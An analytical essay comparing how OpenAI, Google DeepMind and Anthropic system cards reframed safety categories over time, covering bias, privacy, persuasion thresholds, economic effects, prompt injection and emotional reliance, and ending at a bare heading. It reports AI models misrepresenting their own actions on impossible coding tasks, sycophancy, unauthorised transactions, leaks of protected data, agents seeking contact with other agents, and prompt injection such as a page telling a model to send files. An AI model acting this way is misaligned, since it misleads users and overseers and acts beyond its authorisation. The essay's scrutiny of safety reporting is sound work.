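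Adding categories can also distort an average. The simple average of all thirteen rows in the October table rises from 0.746 to 0.878, but the two new rows, mental health and emotional reliance, account for about two thirds of that gain. Without those rows, the average rises from 0.810 to 0.864.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was merging "harassment" with "hate" to remove overlap. The table compares its scores with those from the GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in April.

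| Model | Harassment, April | Hate, April | Merged "hate" row, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.822 | 0.868 | 1.000 |

The first three July scores are identical to the April hate scores. If OpenAI had pooled the hate and harassment tests, each July score would lie between the two April scores. OpenAI may have copied the older models' figures from the previous card without running the merged test on them.

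GPT-5.5's score is harder to explain. OpenAI had already found that its 0.868 on hate came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. Fixing that would raise the score, but it would not turn 0.822 on harassment into a perfect result. OpenAI may have removed many harassment prompts as duplicates or changed the grading.

In the April table, all four models scored lowest on harassment. Those low scores are gone from the July table, and for at least three of the models they could have disappeared without any change in behaviour. Merging harassment with hate may still have been reasonable, since a threat against someone because of their religion is both. But OpenAI could have kept the old harassment row for one more card so that readers could see the merger's effect.

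Harassment still appears elsewhere in the July card. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns in ordinary ChatGPT use would violate its harassment policy. Its April estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 56 per 100,000, but OpenAI has since changed its method and warns that the April estimates are not comparable with the newer ones.

In the same note, OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" and said that the underlying test was unchanged. The scores support this, since all of them, under both names, are multiples of 1/65, as one would expect from the same 65 prompts. The new name is clearer because the row covers only graphic material, while help with violent acts belongs under "violent illicit behavior".

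Google merges categories further than OpenAI does. For Gemini 1.0, it had separate policies on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and child safety. Its cards for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro instead group automated content-safety results under lines for text-to-text, image-to-text and multilingual safety, and report each as a change from an earlier model. Because these results aren't broken down by type of harm, a decrease in hate speech could offset an increase in sexual content without readers being able to tell.

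### Bias: one harm of three kept a regular test

The heading on harms of representation, allocation and quality of service combined stereotypes with unfair shares of opportunities and worse service for some groups. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked mostly at stereotypes. Some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. An early version, asked simply who was getting married, offered only couples of a man and a woman. OpenAI also warned that refusals could be unfair if a model declined to write discriminatory content about one group but wrote it about another.

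By GPT-5, OpenAI's system card had a "Fairness and Bias" section with a single test, the multiple-choice benchmark BBQ. Its questions typically describe two people from different social groups and ask which of them did something that fits a stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the text lacks the answer, so the model should say it cannot tell. In the other version, the text includes the answer, and the model should give it even if it goes against the stereotype. GPT-5's thinking model did about as well as o3 on the ambiguous questions and slightly worse on the others.

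BBQ makes models easy to compare, but it is a narrow substitute for what the testers did in 2023. A model can answer every BBQ question correctly and still assume that every couple is heterosexual when it writes stories.

For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI reported a different test, "first-person fairness". The user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something like a fairytale. GPT-4o judges whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. This test is closer to real use than BBQ, but it compares only male and female names, whereas the 2023 examples also involved religion, disability, race and sexuality.

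GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112 on the bias test, where lower is better, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.0088, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times more likely to bring out bias than ordinary ones, then divided the measured result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. Before that division, GPT-5.5's score was about 0.11.

OpenAI used the name test again for GPT-5.6 in July. The card for the August update has no bias section, though it covers new versions of existing models and may not have been meant to repeat everything.

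The other two harms have fared worse:

- Allocation had no test even in 2023. OpenAI called for careful evaluation before anyone used GPT-4 to distribute opportunities or resources, and pointed to its usage policies, which ruled out high-risk government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and asylum. None of the later bias tests covers it.
- Quality of service had some measurements, but under other headings. For GPT-4, OpenAI noted weaker performance in some languages and referred readers to its technical report. For GPT-5 it had translators put a general-knowledge exam, MMLU, into 13 languages, and reported the results under "Multilingual Performance". The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards have no such section, and the voice cards have lost their comparison of accents.

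The name test is slightly closer to a test of quality of service than BBQ is, since it compares the answers two users receive. But it measures stereotyping, so a model could still pass if it gave Ashley a shorter or less accurate answer than Brian.

Anthropic also has a bias heading, and a separate one for political even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats opposing political views alike. In 2023 OpenAI worried that GPT-4 might reinforce particular "worldviews" as well as social biases. Neither BBQ nor the name test measures whether a model reinforces worldviews, so Anthropic's headings match that concern more closely than OpenAI's own bias tests do.

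### Privacy without the detective work

OpenAI's privacy concern in 2023 was mainly about inference. It found that GPT-4 could connect a Rutgers University email address with a phone number that had a New Jersey area code, and explain that the university was the link. Neither detail reveals much alone, but a model that makes many such connections using outside data might identify a private individual.

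OpenAI promised several safeguards, including automated tests, training the model to reject requests for personal information, and removing such information from the training data where feasible. By 2025, the visible result was a "personal-data" row among the types of disallowed content. In October, OpenAI scored the August model 0.876 on that row and the newer model 0.908. In November, it scored the same two models 0.966 and 1.000.

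Neither document describes the prompts, so the row may include some attempts to identify people. But it measures whether an answer breaks policy, whereas the 2023 card was about the model's ability to find people. OpenAI tests both policy compliance and capability for weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's April 2026 table for GPT-5.5 no longer has the personal-data row, and OpenAI gives no reason in the card. Three of the five models in the November table had perfect scores, so the test may have stopped distinguishing between models, but a harder test would then have been the obvious replacement. The July and August tables for GPT-5.6 don't have the row either.

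Some related privacy tests remain. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose findings OpenAI published with GPT-5, included leaks of private information among its 18 areas of harm. In simulated office work without extra instructions, OpenAI found that Astra disclosed data it should have protected in 4.3 percent of cases, down from 14.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In that test, the model already has the data and fails by disclosing it. This is a different problem from a stalker asking a model to work out where someone lives from scattered posts and photographs.

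OpenAI merged privacy into disallowed content and then removed the privacy row from the main table. The risk has probably grown since then, because GPT-4 needed someone to supply outside data. By the time of GPT-5, ChatGPT had web browsing on by default and could search for that data itself.

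## Persuasion and disinformation: removed by one company, added by another

In 2023 OpenAI had red teamers test GPT-4 as a propaganda tool, and at the end of that year it set capability thresholds for persuasion. It dropped them in April 2025. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for a closely related capability, which it calls harmful manipulation.

### From disinformation to persuasion

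In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI limited "Disinformation and influence operations" to content meant to mislead. Its red teamers found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, though hallucinations made it less useful where accuracy mattered. GPT-4 could write plausible plans, such as how to set two factions of a group against each other, and realistic messages to a particular person if the testers supplied personal details. An early version wrote Facebook posts warning women aged 30 to 45 in San Francisco that abortion might not be safe for them, a request the released version refused.

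GPT-4 could also write text favourable to autocratic governments in several languages, and it was particularly good at picking up slight hints about what the user wanted to hear. OpenAI called these results preliminary and gave no scores. It expected GPT-4 to be more persuasive than GPT-3. Earlier researchers had found GPT-3's political appeals nearly as effective as those written by people.

In December 2023 OpenAI made Persuasion one of the four tracked categories in its first framework. The category covered any content, true or false, that convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. This broadened the category as well as renaming it, since an accurate and very effective leaflet would now count.

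OpenAI worried mainly that a model could produce persuasive content, up to the level of its ability, at almost no cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as one-to-one campaigning or a polished podcast. OpenAI therefore defined the risk levels by comparison with human persuaders.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
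| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with an average person |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

The gap between an average op-ed and a "country-wide change agent" is very wide, and OpenAI did not define the latter phrase. It did say that a model at High could dramatically affect elections and that one at Critical would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before" superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

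### Four models rated Medium

In August 2024, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o changed people's political opinions. Participants read articles by the model or talked to it as a chatbot, and OpenAI compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. This put GPT-4o's text just inside the Medium risk level under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

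To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as human recordings, and its spoken conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 percent for conversations and −0.72 percent for clips, so little of the shift seems to have lasted. OpenAI rated voice Low, but a model's overall rating was that of its highest-risk category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

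OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports four different tests:

- ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Evaluators graded replies by o1 and by people, without knowing whether anyone had actually been convinced by o1's. A reply by o1 had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI would have called more than 95 percent clearly superhuman.
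- In a comparison of short political messages, people chose the more persuasive of two. Before OpenAI added its safeguards, o1 won 47.1 percent of the time against the latest GPT-4o. With the safeguards, it refused the task.
- In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The released o1 obtained a payment in 27 percent of 1,000 conversations, but only 4 percent of the money.
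- In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without GPT-4o guessing what it was. The o1 models did about 20 percent better than GPT-4o.

OpenAI concluded that o1 wrote about as persuasively as people do but did not outperform top human writers, and rated it Medium. The *o3-mini System Card* still includes two persuasion tests with human evaluators, and OpenAI rated that model Medium too.

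By February 2025 only the two games between AI models were left. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment 57 percent of the time, largely because it asked for just two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research agent obtained more money overall. GPT-4.5 also won the codeword game 72 percent of the time. These scores are high, but they measure how well GPT-4.5 influences GPT-4o, which may be a poor substitute for a human voter or fraud target.

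In six months, OpenAI went from measuring changed opinions to collecting human grades, and then to running games between models. Its persuasion rating stayed at Medium throughout. OpenAI seems to have been dissatisfied with these tests. It wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach, because real persuasion also depends on how someone personalises the content, spreads it and presents it over time. The influence operations it had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

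### Five criteria for a tracked risk

Two months later, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, with five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A believable scenario with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
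| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost, or with those skills, using the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right |

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle these risks through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

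When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in its decisions. Persuasion would therefore have stopped receiving Medium ratings even if it had stayed.

### Is the argument sound?

Spelled out, the argument for the removal runs roughly like this:

1. The framework should track only risks that meet all five criteria.
2. Persuasion fails at least one of them.
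3. Rules on use, investigations and action by society as a whole can deal with the risk better.
4. So persuasion needs no threshold and no regular test under the framework.

OpenAI says that a high bar gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve. That is reasonable, but it does not fully justify dropping persuasion. OpenAI had just created Research Categories for abilities that fall short of that bar but might still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear weapons and self-replication there, but did not include persuasion or explain why. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had accepted the narrower weapons category but was "definitely not okay" with dropping persuasion entirely.

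Whether the second premise holds depends on the criterion. Persuasion seems to meet the "net new" criterion fairly well, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it much cheaper, and it originally tracked persuasion because AI could do it cheaply. OpenAI also considered the risk plausible in 2023, when it described how a model rated High could affect elections.

A better objection to tracking persuasion is that it is hard to measure. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Goldman and Kahn of Fortune quote an anonymous AI safety researcher, unaffiliated with OpenAI, who thought the company's decision reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good, and Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. Although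 persuasion may be hard to evaluate, OpenAI had measured opinion change in thousands of people eight months earlier.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion mostly reflects a change in how it judged persuasion, since its threshold for severity hardly moved. In 2023 it defined a catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm or death for many people, and it included persuasion. The later definition sets nearly the same threshold and counts only deaths, injuries and money. OpenAI would probably still defend the removal on grounds of severity, because a shift of a few points in opinion polls, or even a stolen election, would not meet the definition unless it led to one of those harms.

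Mowshowitz thought the only technical ground for the exclusion was the fifth criterion, that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He granted that the criterion makes sense, because a company can worry less about harm that people can repair later. But people persuaded by a model may not want to repair anything and may resist anyone who tries. An election result also stands even if voters change their minds a week later, as many of OpenAI's participants apparently did.

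OpenAI's case is therefore good for the models it had in 2025, which persuaded about as well as ordinary people, but much weaker for the Critical level in its earlier framework. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could surely cause severe harm, and the point of a threshold is to decide what to do before such a model exists.

On the third premise, OpenAI argued that many of the problems require solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject. Such records may help with a faked photograph, but they help much less with a chatbot conversation, where users already know they are talking to a machine.

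The rules on use have limits too. OpenAI can investigate a customer only after the model is available, and rules for customers do not cover a model that manipulates people on its own. Mowshowitz agreed that society and other parts of OpenAI should handle today's ordinary persuasion, but did not think either could cope with the most capable systems. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, said the decision "ignores context", since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

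Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion, one level below the threshold for holding up a release under the old rules. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. There is no direct evidence of that. o1's results were also well short of the persuasiveness of a country-wide change agent.

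### What remained in OpenAI's cards

Disinformation still appears in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which reports how well the models resist jailbreaks. One row of those results covers "abuse, disinformation, hate prompts" together.

| Model | Share of answers that were not unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.999 |
| o3 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o | 0.981 |

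These figures can't be broken down to give a separate score for disinformation. The row also measures whether a model avoids producing forbidden text when someone tries to trick it, not whether the text would convince anyone, so a model could become far more persuasive while its score stayed at 0.999.

The GPT-5 card also has a heading called "Deception", but the results under it reveal little about propaganda. OpenAI placed deception tests under Persuasion in its 2023 framework, whereas in the GPT-5 card deception means that the model misrepresents its own reasoning or actions, for instance by claiming to have finished an impossible coding task. GPT-5's thinking model did this in 17 percent of the coding tests, compared with 47 percent for o3.

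OpenAI moved the category's rules against political manipulation and influence operations to its policies and its investigations of misuse, where much of that work was already happening. It removed the thresholds and the published tests of persuasive ability, and the policies contain nothing to replace them.

### Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation

Google named persuasion as a dangerous capability in its 2023 Gemini 1.0 report, but left it out of the first two versions of its safety framework. In September 2025, it announced a threshold, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level", for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned about models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts.

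Google's category is narrower than OpenAI's old one, because "manipulation" implies an improper method, whereas OpenAI counted any content that changed people's minds. It is debatable whether a model that wins people over with a mass of accurate facts is manipulating them. Google's definition is still wider than disinformation, because someone can manipulate people without telling them anything false.

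Gemini 3 Pro came out two months after the new threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how it tests for manipulation with human participants. Researchers record each person's attitude on a subject, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI. The other two interact with a model, one under "explicit steering" and the other under "non-explicit steering". Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, check whether participants act differently, and debrief them.

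The design separates efficacy (how well manipulation works) from propensity (how readily the model manipulates). OpenAI's tests had concentrated on efficacy. The group without AI provides a baseline, and checking behaviour matters because people may agree with a chatbot without acting on it. The design does not address OpenAI's point about repeated exposure and distribution at scale, but it shows that a company can run controlled tests of manipulation with people, not just with other models.

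Google's commitment is still fairly tentative. It called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced lower warning levels for significant risks that might appear before a model reaches a critical threshold. These levels cover CBRN weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation.

If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. That judgement may take into account what other public models can do. If rivals already offer equally manipulative models with few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's decision to drop its threshold could therefore make it easier for Google to justify a release, although Google would still have tested the model for manipulation.

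Anthropic had no persuasion threshold. It addresses persuasion mainly through its usage policy, which forbids influence operations and election interference, and it has tested how Claude answers questions about elections. OpenAI moved to a similar approach in 2025. Anthropic's separate heading for political even-handedness covers a model favouring one side in ordinary use, rather than deliberate use of the model in a political campaign. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

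### Evidence from 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with far stronger human persuaders than OpenAI had used. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

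| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some came back for a second round after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. In a later experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

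Much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, which a real campaign would have no reason to do, it only tied with the coached debaters.

These results are most relevant to OpenAI's criteria that a risk be measurable and "net new." Persuasion can be measured, at least in text conversations, and the method can distinguish a champion debater from a more persuasive AI model. The results also strengthen the case that the risk is net new, because no campaign in 2021 could have given every voter a private conversation with something more persuasive than a world champion. OpenAI had kept o1 below High partly because it did not outperform top human writers. A current model might outperform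 them, although writing an argument and holding a conversation are different skills.

The experiments provide much weaker evidence of severity. Agreement with a UK policy is a far less serious outcome than thousands of deaths. The participants also knew they were in a study, and people who see political messages in ordinary life can stop reading.

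## Economic effects, racing and overreliance: dropped, and partly brought back

Four headings in OpenAI's GPT-4 card cover harms that build up across many users, companies or countries: economic impacts, acceleration, interactions with other systems, and overreliance. By July 2026, none of them was in the contents list of the GPT-5.6 card. Interactions with other systems and overreliance have partly come back as tests of how a model behaves.

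The table lists the last main card that seems to mention each concern. OpenAI has published many cards and addenda since 2023, so a later one may mention a concern in passing.

| Heading, March 2023 | Last card to mention the concern | Closest successor | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic impacts | GPT-4o, August 2024, in one clause | Separate research on AI and work | Relocation, with no result for each new model |
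| Acceleration | GPT-4, March 2023 | None | Removal |
| Interactions with other systems | GPT-4, March 2023, as a general concern | Tests of prompt injection and of agents | Split, with a narrower scope |
| Overreliance | GPT-4o, August 2024, in passing | Tests of sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health | Split, with a narrower scope |

### Acceleration meant racing

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI used "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition between AI developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It also looked at competition between countries. AI Self-improvement, the framework category for models that speed up AI research, therefore did not develop from this heading. The two are easy to confuse, partly because OpenAI writes in the card's economic section that AI may speed up the development of better AI systems, and then refers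 readers to the acceleration section.

In the August 2024 GPT-4o card, OpenAI used "acceleration" in a different sense, listing the "acceleration of science" among the large changes that such models might bring.

Forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that delaying the GPT-4 launch another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, and it launched without the extra delay. It also doubted how much a quiet launch could achieve, since recent releases had shown that publicity is hard to contain when a model offers new abilities that anyone can try.

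A separate study of international stability found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing their demand for competing products. OpenAI listed several factors that could intensify a race, including government innovation policies, existing export control agreements and scientists passing on know-how informally.

OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates, but its later main cards don't seem to include any. Such forecasts are hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Still, OpenAI could have asked forecasters the same questions before each major launch, so that readers could see whether the expected effect was growing.

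### Economic effects moved out of the cards

In the economic section of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI expected the model to affect even jobs that require years of experience, such as legal services, and warned that competition from a cheap model could lower wages. It also gave an example of how a chatbot might favour established firms. At its most predictable setting, the model always names the same place when someone asks for the best bagels in New York, so if enough people ask, that shop gains many customers.

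OpenAI said it was investing in experiments on how access to models changes workers' performance, in surveys of users and firms, and in a programme giving researchers access. The later GPT-4o card mentioned economic impacts only as an item in a list, with references to other research.

The move to separate publications had started with GPT-4. The conclusion of OpenAI's *GPT-4* card directs readers to the company's other work on subjects including the economy and the labour market. Anthropic also publishes its economic research separately, in its Economic Index, which studies the kinds of work people use Claude for.

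Economic effects are probably better covered in separate research than in system cards. A model's effect on jobs depends on how employers use it, which takes months or years to become clear, and by then several companies' models are contributing to the same effect. But readers of a new system card can no longer find out whether the company expects this model to displace more workers than the last one. OpenAI had only a rough answer to that question in 2023, so readers lost less information than the missing heading suggests.

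### Thin reporting on other social impacts

Developers publish little about economic effects and several other social impacts of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025; later published at ICML 2026) covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

Reuel and colleagues scored the reports on seven dimensions: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each dimension, a report scored 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results.

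Here are the average scores on two of the dimensions in selected quarters:

| Quarter | Models released | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First, 2024 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Third, 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Second, 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Third, 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Reporting on bias became much less detailed and then partly recovered, while reporting on environmental costs did not recover. The starting figure for bias is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If one report had scored 0 instead of 3, the average would have been 0.75. The developers also differ from quarter to quarter, so the rise in late 2025 may reflect which developers released models. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared releases by the same developer. Meta reported bias in detail for Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent model,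 and the study found similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Across all seven dimensions, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored zero on environmental costs and on labour.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 overall, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Some of that gap probably comes from how the sample was chosen. An outside study of bias is included because it tests for bias, but a developer's report is included even if it never mentions bias, in which case it scores zero on bias.

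In the ten interviews, people at for-profit and non-profit developers gave some reasons for the thin reporting. One interviewee from a company said bias was "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". The same interviewee said evaluations often run only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Another said companies leave out environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others blamed a lack of good tests or of staff to run them. Reporting was most consistent on sensitive content, which firms see as a threat to their reputation.

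Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and few people outside Europe and North America responded. The scores also measure how much a developer reports, not how good its tests are, so a detailed account of a poor test can earn a 3. Some of the study's co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample, though Reuel and colleagues say they treated these like the rest.

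The study by Reuel and colleagues also excludes most of what the four GPT-4 headings covered. It leaves out effects on jobs, trust, inequality and the concentration of power because these depend on how people use a model after its release. A developer could fairly leave them out of a system card for the same reason, but that doesn't justify omitting electricity use or the pay of data workers, which the developer is in the best position to know.

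### From connected systems to prompt injection

In the chemistry test under "Interactions with other systems", the red teamer used GPT-4 to find substitutes for a harmless leukaemia drug and tried to order one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home, and OpenAI could not tell whether this was a mistake.

The rest of the section covered how systems affect one another. OpenAI warned that if several banks used GPT-4 to think about risks to the economy, they might all make the same decision at once and create a new danger. It also mentioned pricing programs that learn to collude and recommendation systems that polarise their users.

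Later tests on this subject mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 has a section on these attacks, which OpenAI says are relevant because GPT-5 can browse the web and use connectors (links to services such as email). OpenAI tested attacks through web pages and tool output, and in coding tasks.

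Scores have since risen quickly. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9 percent of attacks in its connector test and GPT-5.5 resisted 100.0 percent. On stronger attacks through search and function calls, the figure rose from 42.3 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 91.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced both tests with attacks from an automated red-teaming system. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can usually try again, Gray Swan's estimates give a better idea of the remaining risk.

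OpenAI also tests what agents do when nobody is attacking them. In simulated office work without extra instructions, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8 percent for Astra and 38.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With instructions on when to ask for approval, which OpenAI includes by default for users, the rates fell to 4.3 and 7.4 percent.

OpenAI added tests of communication between agents after the Hugging Face incident, and these come closest to the original concern about systems affecting one another. On very hard cybersecurity problems, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43 percent of sampled runs, while Astra did so in under 4 percent. OpenAI says these measurements do not cover communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, although its staff had noticed this happening.

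None of these tests addresses the example of the banks. A prompt injection needs an attacker, and a bad transaction is an identifiable mistake. The banks' model might give each bank sensible advice, and the danger would come from all of them following it. OpenAI could build a rough test fairly easily by describing the same market to a model on behalf of many imaginary banks and measuring how often it recommends the same move.

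### From overreliance to flattery and attachment

Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that cautious wording might make overreliance worse, because people came to trust a model that sounded careful. OpenAI also advised developers to consider how changes in a model's tone or apparent personality might affect users. It mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, only in a footnote to a sentence about biases and worldviews.

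A change in tone caused this kind of trouble in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. The GPT-5 card that August had a section on the problem. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its thinking model 0.040. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some improvement on a similar test was to be expected. In early measurements of real use, which are better evidence, sycophancy was 69 percent lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users. The GPT-5.6 card has no heading for sycophancy.

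Concern about emotional reliance also predates the tests for it. During early testing of GPT-4o, which included red teaming and trials by OpenAI's own staff, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but worth studying over longer periods, and it did not score emotional reliance.

The scores came in October 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, contrary to OpenAI's policies. The mental health test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Higher scores are better on both tests.

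| Card | What OpenAI grades | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last answer in a fixed conversation | ChatGPT default, August version | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| October 2025 | Last answer in a fixed conversation | ChatGPT default, October version | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| March 2026 | Every answer in a simulated conversation | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.985 | 0.992 |
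| July 2026 | Every answer in a simulated conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Every answer in a simulated conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | 0.981 | 0.961 |

Scores rise sharply between the first two rows, but the August model was bound to score badly because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models gave poor answers. A footnote explains that the tests did not exist when that model launched, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. Readers can't use the August scores to work out how common the problem had been, and 0.273 does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled almost three quarters of conversations with people in a crisis. The update may well have helped a lot, since OpenAI estimates that it cut the number of poor responses by 65 to 80 percent.

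OpenAI made both tests part of its standard checks before release, starting with GPT-5.1 in November. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than the model it replaced on the emotional reliance test, but better in early measurements of real conversations. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement in real conversations.

The tests changed in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), another model now plays a difficult user and responds to what the tested model writes. This is more realistic, because an unhealthy attachment usually grows over a long exchange. But the score is now the share of all answers that comply with policy, so a model would score 0.95 despite giving one harmful answer in every twenty-answer conversation.

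The simulated test seems fairly stable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored almost the same when OpenAI tested it again in August. The test can also detect when a model does worse than its predecessors. In the July card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.820 on mental health, compared with 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both categories.

Readers may still have trouble finding these results because they were under "Disallowed Content" in March, "Health" in July, "Safety" in August and "Health" again in September.

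### Why some concerns came back

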